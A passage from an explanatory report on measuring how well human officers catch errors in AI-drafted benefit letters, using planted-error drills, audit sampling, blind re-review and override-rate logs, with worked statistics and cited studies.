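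If officers catch planted and real errors equally often, a catch rate of 70% would mean that 90 of the office's 300 monthly errors escape, with an interval of about 54 to 136. That range includes the 60 escaped errors expected from careful review but not the 180 expected from rushed review, so the result would be enough for an office that only wanted to know whether its review had collapsed.

Smaller differences within the 40 letters are much less certain. Suppose officers caught 17 of 20 errors in the mornings (85%) and 11 of 20 in the afternoons (55%). The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 53 percentage points. The office has good reason to investigate the afternoons, perhaps by planting more letters then, but it does not yet know how much changing the shifts would achieve.

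Distinguishing a loss of ability from a greater reluctance to object takes even more data, because the false alarm rate is also uncertain. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 errors and 100 correct items would measure d′, the ability to tell good items from bad, with a standard error of about 0.25 when reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct items. A 95% interval would extend about 0.5 either side of the estimate. With 400 correct items, the standard error would fall to 0.16. Correct letters are plentiful in live work, so adding them to the analysis takes only the time needed to verify them.

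### Why drills judge a process better than a person

An officer who meets two planted errors a month will have seen five after about ten weeks. Even if she catches all five, her true catch rate could be as low as about 55%, because someone with that rate would catch five out of five about once in 20 attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%). The perfect score rules out very poor checking but does not show that she is careful.

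A bad score is also weak evidence. If the office required anyone who missed two or more of the five errors to take a course, a careful officer who catches 80% of errors would still have a 26% chance of being sent on it through bad luck. If all five officers were equally careful, the chance that at least one of them would have to go would be 78%. A rushed officer who catches only 40% of errors would avoid the course 9% of the time.

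Buser and colleagues measured this problem with the airport data. They used *reliability*, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation is real and 30% is chance. They regard 0.7 as enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but cite advice that a score with consequences for a person should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The number of fictional threats each screener had to see was large:

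| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Scores rose because screeners improved, or perhaps came to recognise the stored images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the differences between them became smaller and harder to measure. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score gets close to 90%.

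The figures follow a simple rule, the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the letters officers differ from one another about as much as the screeners did, 100 planted errors each would give a reliability of 0.7. After six months, each officer would have seen 12, so k would be 0.12 and the reliability about 0.22. Nearly four fifths of the variation in their scores would be luck. At two planted letters a month, collecting the 159 that screeners needed in the first half-year for a reliability of 0.8 would take more than six years, and officers would change a great deal in that time.

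Airports can make more use of individual scores because their screeners saw an average of 345 fictional threats every six months. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below a set score, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results. But about half of the screeners saw too few threats in the first six months for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.9, and none saw enough in the last six months.

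The letters office should therefore combine its officers' results and use them to judge the process, which doesn't require ranking the officers. If most officers miss the same out-of-date benefit rate, something is probably wrong with the reference table or the screen. If they catch wrong amounts but overlook missing appeal rights, the office can add a check for appeal rights before release.

The rules given to staff at the start should say that no one will lose pay, face discipline or get a worse appraisal because of a planted letter. Line managers should see only the combined figures. Hunter and colleagues would flag a person as potentially over-reliant after a single missed mistake and begin with a warning. A private conversation is reasonable at that stage, since it takes little time and the officer may learn something, but a single miss could not justify a formal warning on her record.

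This does not protect an officer who refuses to do the job. If the log shows that she approved 25 letters in one minute, her manager can ask her about that directly, and would have the same grounds to ask if the office had never run a drill.

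## Do planted errors show how well real errors are caught?

In the drills, officers caught 28 of 40 planted errors. The office can use that result to estimate how many real errors officers missed, but only if it assumes they catch planted and real errors equally often. Some AI reviewers do much better on planted errors than on real ones. Researchers have made far fewer such comparisons for human reviewers, and the results are mixed.

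### Estimating the errors that remain

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace this kind of estimate to a 1972 paper by Mills. One member of a software team put errors into a program and another looked for them. The method is also called the labelled fishes problem, according to *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013). If a biologist marks 40 fish and later nets 28 of them, she can assume that the net also caught about 70% of the unmarked fish. For errors, the formula is:

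real errors = real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

The office first has to count the real errors that officers found, which means checking the letters they sent back, because some of those were correct. Suppose the office does this for a random tenth of the 40,000 letters from the four months of drills, and confirms that officers stopped 84 real errors in those 4,000 letters. The estimate is 84 × 40 ÷ 28 = 120 real errors, of which officers missed 36. Across all the letters, that would be 90 missed errors a month.

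If officers in fact catch only half of the real errors, the 4,000 letters contained 168 and officers missed 84, equivalent to 210 a month for the whole office. The drill would have produced the same counts in both cases, so the office cannot use those counts to tell which estimate is right.

| Share of real errors caught | Real errors in the 4,000 letters | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 105 | 21 |
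| 70% | 120 | 36 |
| 60% | 140 | 56 |
| 50% | 168 | 84 |
| 40% | 210 | 126 |

A confidence interval does not account for this problem. The drill's interval of 55% to 82% implies between about 19 and 70 missed errors, so the figure of 84 lies outside the range. If the office planted 400 errors and officers caught 280, the range would narrow to about 29 to 45. The office would then be more confident in its estimate, even though the estimate could still be wrong by half.

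The estimate is most likely to fail for the errors that are hardest to find. Aurigemma and Panko cite a 1998 paper by Malaiya and Denton, which found that the method had worked for easy errors but not for difficult ones. In the earlier example, officers caught 195 errors in total, made up of 82% of the 200 wrong digits and 31% of the 100 misapplied rules. If the office had planted only wrong digits, it would have estimated that there were 238 real errors (195 ÷ 0.82) and that officers had missed 43. They actually missed 105, about two thirds of which were misapplied rules.

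### Why planted errors can be easier or harder to find

A planted error may not fit the rest of the document. Suppose a claimant owes £540, to be repaid in 12 instalments of £45. If the AI misreads the debt as £450, it will probably work out instalments of £37.50, and the figures in the letter will agree. If the drill lead changes only the total, the letter will show a debt of £450 and 12 instalments of £45. An officer could notice the mismatch without opening the case file.

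In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of flaw in contradictions that an AI had inserted into research papers. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The raters saw no genuine mistakes for comparison, and some genuine mistakes might also have read badly.

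Planted errors also depend on what their author thinks a mistake looks like. According to software research that Aurigemma and Panko review, people tend to plant faults that are simple to define and may not think of some that occur naturally. In one study they describe, a single researcher planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet, ran four of the five checking programs on it, and judged whether each had found them. In the letters office, the drill lead makes up all the errors, so the drills will leave out any kind of error she doesn't think of.

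The drill lead also deliberately leaves out errors that some officers would not know how to find, so the drill's catch rate is higher than the rate for all errors. Suppose that a fifth of the real errors can be found only in files that officers cannot open, and that officers catch 70% of the rest, or 56% of all real errors. The 84 real errors they stopped would then be 56% of 150, and they would have missed 66.

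Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. A drill lead who wants to challenge experienced staff may choose unusually subtle mistakes. Officers may also have learned where to look for a mistake the AI makes every week, whereas each planted error is new to them.

Finally, planting errors can change how carefully people check. Lijo tested whether telling an AI reviewer different error rates changed how it checked short business briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none.

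An officer might adjust her checking in a similar way. In Lijo's model of checking time, with the values used earlier, an officer who knows that 3% of drafts contain an error catches 72% of errors. If the office planted errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, and she came to expect errors in 5.9% of drafts, she would catch 86%. The office would measure that higher rate during the drills, but it would fall back to 72% once the drills stopped and she noticed the change. Planting one error per thousand letters would raise her catch rate only to 73%.

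### Comparisons with AI reviewers

The largest reported gap between scores on planted and real errors is in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* by Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026). They tested five AI models as code reviewers, using 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 changes from real bug fixes. They scored each model from 0 to 1, combining the share of bugs it found with the share of its warnings that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

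Much of this gap may have other causes, such as the length of the changes. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with five for the planted ones. Kumar and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as changes got longer. But every change under 10 lines had a planted bug and every change over 50 lines was real, so their data cannot separate the effect of length from that of planting.

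The answer key for the real bugs was also unreliable. A program had made it by marking the lines that each fix removed or changed as the bug, so it may have included lines that a programmer was only tidying up. On a separate set of 50 real changes, with answers written by people, the same model scored 0.364, which is less than half its score on planted bugs but more than five times its score on the first set of real bugs.

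Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, measured how much a formatting clue helped AI models find planted errors. Panda altered one figure in each of a set of company accounts and asked the models whether the accounts were consistent. Some alterations left stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, found all 62 of these errors. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, the model found 79%.

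This comparison is cleaner because it used the same accounts and the same altered items throughout. It shows that a fifth of a perfect score can come from a small formatting flaw. All the errors were planted, so the comparison does not show how many real errors the model would find.

Teo and colleagues compared four AI review systems on planted contradictions and on real mistakes in 211 withdrawn papers, whose authors had explained what was wrong. For the real mistakes, they counted a match either when the review identified exactly the same problem or, more loosely, when it raised a similar one:

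| AI review system | Planted contradictions found | Real mistakes found, loose match | Real mistakes found, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR (Teo and colleagues' system) | 41.0% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% |

Teo and colleagues write that all the systems did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, but their figures support this only for MLR and LLM-Review. AI Reviewer did better on real mistakes under both ways of counting, and AgentReview did about three times as well on them under the looser one. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed to review machine-learning papers. So an office cannot estimate how well an AI reviewer catches real errors by applying a standard discount to its planted-error score.

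### Comparisons with people

Aurigemma and Panko studied natural errors in spreadsheets that business students had made for an earlier course, all projecting the same company's income for two years. Because the task had a single right answer, the researchers could identify the errors without planting any. Other students then each inspected one of the spreadsheets. They found natural errors about as often as people in earlier experiments had found planted ones, which was usually 50% to 80% of the time.

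Software did much worse on the natural errors than on the planted ones. Students checked whether two programs had usefully flagged each of 97 natural errors. They were told to give the programs the benefit of the doubt, but the results were still so poor that Aurigemma and Panko call the programs "almost useless". In the study with 17 planted errors, the two best programs scored 80% and 84%. Those were different programs, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference. The results for people also come from different spreadsheets and different groups of students.

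One possible explanation is that programs depend more than people do on visible traces of an error. Aurigemma and Panko note that a mistake in planning a formula is less likely to leave a trace than a slip in typing it. A person who understands the task can still see that a correctly typed formula calculates the wrong thing. If so, officers who know the benefit rules will depend less on clues in letters with planted errors than an AI checker or a newcomer will.

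Evidence from airports is less favourable to planted errors, because screeners found a smaller share of the real items in covert tests than of the fictional ones. But testers had chosen and packed the real items, so this compares two kinds of test, and nobody knows how many weapons passengers carried through undetected.

Some of the fictional items may have been easier to spot because they looked wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners judged that 26% depicted an unrealistic scenario. One example from the interviews was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. When the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray, 65% of the images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% when it had placed the item in a bag. An airport could improve its test considerably by placing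 more of the items in bags.

### Making planted errors more realistic

The most realistic errors are ones that the AI has already made. The office can collect them from letters that officers sent back, and from complaints and appeals. It can then reuse the original drafts as tests, with different names and addresses. Someone has to remove personal details from the letter and the case file, and old errors become less useful when the office updates the AI.

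Replayed errors are not representative of real errors either. They come from letters that an officer sent back, where at least one officer could find the error, or from letters that led to complaints after an officer had missed it. Neither source includes errors that nobody noticed. The office can find some of these by carefully rechecking a random selection of released letters, which takes more time but produces the best material for future drills.

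To plant a new error, the drill lead can have the AI draft the letter from an altered case file, as with the invented claimant. The instalments will then agree with the wrong total, as they would in a real mistake. She still has to read the whole draft in case the AI has introduced another error.

The office should also match planted errors to real ones in type and severity. In Teo and colleagues' benchmark, among groups with at least 40 cases, MLR found 73% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims but only 15% of those furthest from them. A test made up only of the first kind would have given MLR a detection rate almost twice its average of 41%.

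It is difficult to plant the same mix of error types that occurs in real work, because the office's records contain mostly errors that are easy to catch. In the earlier example, officers stop 164 wrong digits and 31 misapplied rules a month. Wrong digits make up two thirds of the real errors but 84% of the recorded ones. If the drill used the recorded proportions, officers would catch 74% of the planted errors, compared with 65% of the real ones.

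The office can avoid this by making a separate estimate for each type of error. If officers catch 31% of planted rule errors and stop 31 real ones, there were about 100 real rule errors in total. But each estimate then depends on fewer letters, which makes it less precise. If the office planted 20 rule errors and officers caught six, the total number of real rule errors, including the 31 they stopped, could be anywhere from about 60 to 210.

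Drills should include omissions, such as a missing paragraph about appeal rights. Aurigemma and Panko criticise two earlier spreadsheet studies for planting few errors in which required logic was missing. Omissions are easy to plant because the drill lead only has to delete some text and close the gap, but the office first needs a list of what each type of letter must contain.

The office can mix 20 planted errors with 20 real ones and ask people to say which are which, to find out whether the planted ones stand out. Someone who guesses will get about 20 right, and has only a 4% chance of getting 26 or more. A rater who does that well has probably noticed a difference, and the drill lead should ask what it was. At four minutes a letter, each rater needs nearly three hours, and the office cannot use those letters to test the same person later. Even if raters can't tell the two sets apart,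 the errors may still not be equally hard to catch, because raters know that every letter contains an error and never have to decide whether to look for one.

Planting errors at a low rate keeps drills from changing how carefully officers check, but collecting results takes longer. At ten letters a month, the office needs more than three years to plant 400 errors.

The office should also retire each planted letter after use, since officers talk to one another and may remember an odd case. At ten minutes a letter, replacing 120 a year takes 20 hours. New errors may be easier or harder to catch than the old ones, which would look like a change in the officers' performance. To prevent this, the drill lead can prepare a year's supply in advance and choose from it at random each month.

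### Comparing teams, shifts and dates

Planted-error results are safer for comparing groups than for estimating the share of real errors each group catches. Suppose one team catches 80% of planted errors and another catches 60%. If both teams are 0.7 times as likely to catch a real error as a planted one, their real catch rates are 56% and 42%. The first team is still better, and the organisation can tell this without knowing the 0.7 figure.

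The weaker team misses twice as many planted errors as the stronger team, 40 out of 100 compared with 20, but it would miss only about a third more real errors, 58 out of 100 compared with 44. The comparison on planted errors therefore does not show how many more faulty letters the weaker team lets through.

Even ranking teams by how many planted errors they catch is reliable only if whatever makes planted errors different from real ones affects every team equally. Panda's rounded accounts show that this assumption can fail badly with AI reviewers. With the stray decimals, Claude Sonnet 4 found 34 percentage points more of the errors than Llama 4 Maverick. After rounding, the gap was 13 points, because Claude Sonnet 4's score fell while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed the same. Similarly, a team that has learned to recognise the drill lead's style might score well without catching more real errors.

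Comparing the same officers on different shifts avoids some of these problems, particularly if the drill lead assigns letters to mornings and afternoons at random. If officers catch fewer planted errors in the afternoon, the office has good reason to worry about real errors too. But crude planted errors may be easy to catch even when people are tired, so officers may be missing more of the difficult real errors even if the catch rate stays the same.

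Every comparison also needs enough different errors. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared versions of an AI code reviewer on eight planted cases, with three attempts at each. One version found the error in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. If all the attempts were independent, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much by chance 1.7% of the time. After Kwon allowed for reusing the same eight cases, the figure was 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold.

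The same thing would happen if the office showed the same four planted letters to ten officers on each shift. It would have 40 results per shift but only four different errors, so if one of the morning letters had an unusually easy error, it could affect ten of that shift's results. Forty different errors, each seen by one officer, would be better evidence, but the drill lead would have to prepare ten times as many letters.

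Comparisons of drill results over time become unreliable when the office changes its AI system. Suppose a new version gets fewer digits wrong but misapplies the rules more often. Officers could still catch 70% of the old planted errors while their catch rate on real errors fell. The office therefore needs examples of the new version's mistakes before comparing results across the change.

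## What can samples and logs of past reviews show?

The letters an office sent out last month contain the real errors its officers missed. The office can look for those errors by rechecking a sample of the letters, without planting errors of its own. It can also examine the logs its software kept while officers worked. Both methods are cheaper than drills, but their results are easy to misread.

### Choosing what to count

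Audit sampling means checking some past items to estimate an error rate for all of them. In the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US listed companies, the *population* is the full set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. For the letters office, that is the 10,000 letters sent in a month. A *deviation* is a failure to carry out the control as prescribed. The *tolerable rate* is the highest deviation rate the auditor would accept without changing their view of the control.

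The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it. A rate of 10% or more may be reasonable if the auditor relies on the control less or has more supporting evidence. The auditor also decides how much risk to accept that the sample will make the control look more effective than it is. A common choice is 5% to 10%, where a 5% risk corresponds to 95% confidence.

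What the office counts as a failure makes a great difference. Take the earlier case of rushed officers who check half of their letters properly and approve the other half unread, so that 180 of the month's letters go out with a serious error. Someone who samples 59 of the letters could look for any of these:

| What counts as a failure | Share of letters that fail | Chance that all 59 letters pass |
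|---|---|---|
| The log contains no approval | 0% | 100% |
| The officer did not compare the letter with the case file | 50% | almost 0% |
| The letter contains a serious error | 1.8% | 34% |

Inspecting the sign-offs would not show which letters went unread, because officers signed off every letter. Comparing each sampled letter with its case file again would reveal the errors in the sample, but it would not identify most of the unread letters, because the 5,000 unread letters contain only 150 errors. PCAOB similarly notes that in accounts, a payment without the required approval may still be proper, so deviations from required procedures usually outnumber the errors they cause.

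Counting skipped checks would be the fastest way to identify these officers, but the office can do this only if each check leaves a record. If officers have to type in the repayment figure from the case file before they see the draft, a missing figure means the check was skipped. One sample can then serve both purposes. The PCAOB allows this if the sample is large enough for whichever purpose needs the larger one and the auditor evaluates the two results separately.

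### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a share p of all letters contain an error, and the office picks n letters at random. Each letter has a chance of 1 − p of being free of error, so the chance that all n are free of error is (1 − p)ⁿ. (This treats the picks as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the population.) To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the office needs a sample so large that a rate of p would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

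(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 5%, the answer is 58.4, so the office needs 59 clean letters. For small rates, the office needs about 3/p letters, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 5%, that gives 60, the number in PCAOB's example. If the tolerable rate is 5% and an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

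An office that wants to allow one error has to add the chance of finding exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of 5%, the smallest sample that satisfies this is 93 letters. The office has to choose between 59 and 93 before it starts. If it checks 59 letters, finds one error, and then decides to continue to 93, a process with a 5% error rate would pass about 7.5% of the time.

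The size of the population hardly matters unless it is very small, so 59 letters would also be enough for an office that sends 100,000 a month. The 95% means that a process with an error rate of 5% or more would produce a sample with no errors at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the error rate is below 5%.

Lijo uses the rule to ask when an office could stop checking an AI's drafts altogether. With the costs used earlier, it could stop once the AI's error rate fell below about 0.85%. To show this with 95% confidence, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Even an AI that errs in only 0.3% of drafts would pass this test only about 35% of the time.

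### Why a clean sample says little about the catch rate

Errors escape in 0.6% of letters under careful review and 1.8% under rushed review. The chance that 59 sampled letters are all correct is:

- Careful review: 0.994⁵⁹ = 70%
- Rushed review: 0.982⁵⁹ = 34%
- No review at all: 0.97⁵⁹ = 17%

The rushed office passes about one time in three, and an office whose officers approve everything unread passes about one time in six. When either office passes, the sample correctly supports the claim that fewer than 5% of letters are wrong. But only 3% of the AI's drafts were wrong to begin with, so an office that adopts the auditors' 5% limit for escaped errors has set a standard that the drafts meet without any review.

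A clean sample is still some evidence that review was careful. If managers thought beforehand that careful and rushed review were equally likely, a clean sample of 59 would lower the chance that review was rushed from 50% to about 33%. A sample with two or more errors would be stronger evidence that review was rushed, because 29% of samples from the rushed office would have that many, compared with only 5% from the careful one. PCAOB similarly notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

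A larger clean sample would rule out rushed review, but careful officers would rarely produce one:

| Error rate to rule out | Letters needed with no errors | Letters needed with one error allowed | Chance that the "no errors" sample is clean: careful review | Chance that the "no errors" sample is clean: rushed review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 84% | 59% |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 70% | 34% |
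| 2% | 149 | 236 | 41% | 7% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 17% | 0.4% |

With 299 letters, the rushed office would almost never pass, but the careful office would fail five times out of six. The zero-failure rule suits failures that should hardly ever happen, such as a letter that nobody approved, but not escaped errors, because even a good review lets some through.

To tell careful review from rushed review, the letters office needs to check a larger sample and allow some errors. In 1,000 letters, it would expect to find 6 errors if officers review carefully and 18 if they rush. If it passes samples with up to 10 errors, it will wrongly fail careful officers about 4% of the time and wrongly pass rushed ones about 3% of the time. Rechecking 1,000 letters at four minutes each takes about 67 hours, which the office could spread over several months if the AI and the staff do not change much over that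 time.

### Sampling the letters that officers approved

Letters that officers sent back are the easiest to sample. They are few, the officer has usually given a reason, and managers may already discuss them. But they include only errors that officers caught, so they cannot show how many errors officers missed. Auditors have the same problem when they look for unrecorded purchases in a list of recorded ones. The PCAOB advises sampling from a source that includes the missing items. For unrecorded purchases, that could be the company's later payments.

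For the letters office, the best source is the dispatch record, because it lists every letter sent. A sample from the review log would miss any letter that a software fault released without review. The dispatch record also holds the version the claimant received. If an officer found a wrong amount but the system sent the uncorrected draft, the log would record a successful review, and only the dispatched letter would show the error.

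Every letter from the whole period needs a chance of being selected. The office can choose letters at random, or take every tenth letter from a random starting point. It should not replace a letter with another because the case file is missing. The PCAOB ordinarily counts an item that the auditor cannot test as a deviation, since otherwise an organisation could improve its results by losing records.

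### The elusion test

Lawyers have developed this approach further, because a company in a lawsuit may have to search a huge number of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Reviewers, usually with the help of software, discard the documents that look irrelevant. In an *elusion test*, lawyers count the relevant documents in a random sample of the discarded ones. This lets them estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

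A low elusion rate can still mean that reviewers missed a large share of the relevant documents. Suppose reviewers search 100,000 documents, find 1,000 relevant ones and discard the other 99,000. Lawyers then sample 2,000 of the discarded documents and find that 10 are relevant. The elusion rate is only 0.5%, but 0.5% of 99,000 is 495 missed documents, so reviewers found about 1,000 out of 1,495, or 67%. Lawyers call this percentage *recall*, and it is the same as the catch rate. Even if the lawyers had sampled 600 documents and found none relevant, the elusion rate could still be as high as 0.5%, by the 3/p shortcut.

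In the letters office, approved letters take the place of discarded documents. To turn its sample into a catch rate, the office also has to count the errors that officers caught, by confirming which of the letters they sent back were really wrong:

catch rate = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + estimated errors missed)

Suppose the office confirms 240 caught errors in a month and finds 6 errors in a sample of 1,000 dispatched letters. At that rate, 60 errors would have escaped across all the month's letters, making the catch rate 240 ÷ 300, or 80%. With only 6 errors in the sample, the number that escaped could plausibly be from about 28 to 130, so the catch rate could be from about 65% to 90%. This range is wide, but it excludes the rushed officers' catch rate of 40%, and it is based on real errors.

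### Sampling risky conditions more heavily

A monthly average can hide a Friday afternoon when reviewers missed many errors. To avoid this, the office can divide its letters into groups, called *strata*, and sample each group separately. Sensible ways to group the letters include by reviewer, the reviewer's length of service, hour of the day and queue length.

In the earlier case, officers rush a quarter of the letters, and they miss 45 errors in those 2,500 and another 45 in the remaining 7,500. A simple random sample of 1,000 letters would include only about 250 rushed ones. The office instead samples 500 from each group and finds 3 missed errors in the carefully reviewed letters and 9 in the rushed ones.

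It must not simply add these up. Twelve errors in 1,000 letters would suggest that 120 errors escape each month, which is too many, because rushed letters make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the post. PCAOB has auditors project each group's result separately and then add the projections:

- Careful reviews: 7,500 × 3/500 = 45
- Rushed reviews: 2,500 × 9/500 = 45
- Total: 90 escaped errors a month

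In this example, the total is about as precise as one from a plain random sample of the same size, and the office has twice as many rushed letters to learn from.

The groups should not become too small, so it is enough to divide the letters by one or two factors at a time. If the office divided 1,000 letters by officer (five people), time of day (morning or afternoon) and queue length (long or short), it would have 20 groups of 50. Even where review was rushed, 40% of these groups would contain no errors.

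In 2004 the SEC, the US securities regulator, published an auditing standard, since replaced, that is useful for deciding whose work to sample. Under it, auditors were to test a control more when the work took more judgement or the person doing it was less competent, which in the letters office means sampling more work from newcomers. But it also warned that an employee who performed a control well in the past may have become "complacent, distracted", which sampling would miss if the office exempted its experienced staff.

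Some letters are too important to check only by sampling. The PCAOB advises auditors to individually examine any items for which they could not accept the risk of sampling. Similarly, the office might recheck every letter about an eviction and sample the rest.

### Blind re-review

The person who rechecks the letters can also miss errors, especially if she knows that a colleague has already approved them. The Greek teachers similarly stayed close to a mark they thought a colleague had set. *Blind re-review* avoids part of this problem by having a second person check each letter without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

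In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on people and AI models checking AI-written software, Ghanem (2026) argues that a reviewer's independence depends on how the organisation arranges the review. Ghanem predicts that people who see a machine's verdict before recording their own will miss more of the errors that the machine misses, but has not tested this.

For a blind re-review, the letters office could take a random sample of approved drafts and add some that officers sent back, all in their original form. It removes the first officer's name, comments and decision. The second reviewer gets the case files, the current benefit rules and enough time, and records whether she would release each letter. When she disagrees with the first officer, a third person looks at both sets of reasons without knowing who gave which.

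It is important to include letters that officers sent back, because if every letter in the pile had already been approved, the second reviewer would know the first decision. After a careful first review, only 0.6% of the approved letters would contain errors, compared with 3% of the original drafts, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Adding 30 letters with known errors to 1,000 approved ones would raise the rate to about 3.5% and give the office a rough estimate of the share of errors the second reviewer catches.

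She still sees the AI's draft, so it can mislead her just as it misled the first officer. For a small part of the sample, the office could ask her to work out the decision from the case file before opening the letter.

She should not recheck her own work. The standard that the SEC published barred auditors from relying on tests of a control done by the people who perform it, because those people are not objective enough. An office with five officers would probably have to borrow someone from another office, since officers who review each other's letters may go easy on their friends.

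**When the second reviewer raises false alarms.** The results are useless without the third person's decision, because the second reviewer will flag some correct letters. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 approved letters, 6 of them wrong, and the second reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct letters. She will flag about 5 wrong letters and 50 correct ones. If the office counted all 55 as escaped errors, it would estimate that about 550 errors escape each month, although the AI made only 300.

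**When the second reviewer misses errors.** PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise the errors in them, so a larger sample does not solve this problem. If the office knows what share of the remaining errors the second reviewer finds, it can correct for her misses:

errors that escaped = errors she finds ÷ her catch rate

The catch rate in this formula must be her rate for errors that one officer has already missed. These are harder to catch than average, because the first officer has removed most of the easy ones. In the earlier example, officers catch 195 errors and miss 105, of which 36 are wrong digits and 69 are misapplied rules. A second reviewer who rechecks every letter, and who also catches 82% of wrong digits and 31% of misapplied rules, would find about 30 of the missed digits and 21 of the missed rules, or 51 in total. Her catch rate would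 be 48% on these missed errors, compared with 65% on the original drafts.

| How the office treats the second reviewer's result | Estimated errors missed | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that she found everything | 51 | 79% |
| Corrects with her 65% rate for original drafts | 78 | 71% |
| Corrects with her 48% rate for errors already missed once | 105 | 65% |

Only the last line is right. The office can get close to it by correcting the counts of wrong digits and misapplied rules separately, using the second reviewer's catch rate for each. It could also choose a second reviewer who knows the rules much better than the officers do, which would leave less to correct.

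Each confirmed error also needs an explanation. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether a failure came from carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or something deliberate. Six errors in 1,000 letters are too few to measure much, but if four of them involve the same benefit rule, the office can act on that straight away. It should also write to the six claimants affected.

### The override rate

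Unlike samples, logs cover every letter, and they cost almost nothing to analyse. But they record only what officers did on the screen, so an office has to infer the rest.

The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. Suppose officers override 0.5% of the letters office's 10,000 drafts, or 50 a month. If 3% of the drafts contain a serious error, there were 300 errors to find. Even if every override was justified, officers caught at most 50 of the 300, or one in six. In general:

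catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

This test is quick and powerful, but it needs a measured error rate. The office can get one by having someone carefully check a random sample of drafts before the officers see them. If 30 of 1,000 sampled drafts are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2.1% and 4.3%. Even at the lower figure, officers who override 0.5% of drafts catch no more than 24% of the errors.

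Without an error rate, a low override rate proves nothing, because reviewers may have had very little to override. Officers who override 0.5% of drafts might be catching every error made by an AI that is wrong only 0.5% of the time. A high override rate is no proof of good review either, since it may consist mostly of false alarms:

| Situation | Errors caught | Correct letters rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
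|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers | 240 | 485 | 7.3% | 80% |
| Officers who have become worse at telling good letters from bad | 120 | 485 | 6.1% | 40% |
| Officers who approve half of the letters unread | 120 | 243 | 3.6% | 40% |
| Careful officers who raise no false alarms | 240 | 0 | 2.4% | 80% |
| Officers who want stronger evidence before they object | 120 | 30 | 1.5% | 40% |
| Officers who catch everything, with an AI that errs in 0.5% of drafts | 50 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% |

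The best officers in this table have the lowest override rate, while some of the worst have a rate close to the highest. A manager who set a minimum override rate of 3% would penalise two of the three good groups and approve two of the three bad ones. Officers could also meet the minimum by rejecting a few correct letters each day.

Checking whether overrides were justified takes little work and helps explain changes in the override rate. If an officer's rate falls from 7.3% to 2.4% over her first year, she may have stopped raising false alarms while catching as many errors as before, or she may be catching half as many and still rejecting some correct letters. The first explanation is likely if all of her recent overrides turn out to be justified, and the second is likely if only half do.

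Changes like this are common enough to expect. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Some said they checked less once the system had proved reliable, or when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. Several realised only after something went visibly wrong that they had not been paying attention. The study is small and relies on people's memories, but it suggests that a rising approval rate could reflect either sensible delegation or an unnoticed lapse in attention, which would look the same in an approval log.

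### Review times, runs of approvals and opened files

Ghanem proposes a set of indicators for whether human oversight is working. They are a proposal and not the result of an experiment, and Ghanem does not set numerical thresholds for them. These are the ones that an office could calculate from logs and regular tests, with some ways in which each could mislead:

| What the reviewer needs | Ghanem's indicator | How it could mislead the letters office |
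|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when working without the AI | An officer may work differently when she has a draft in front of her |
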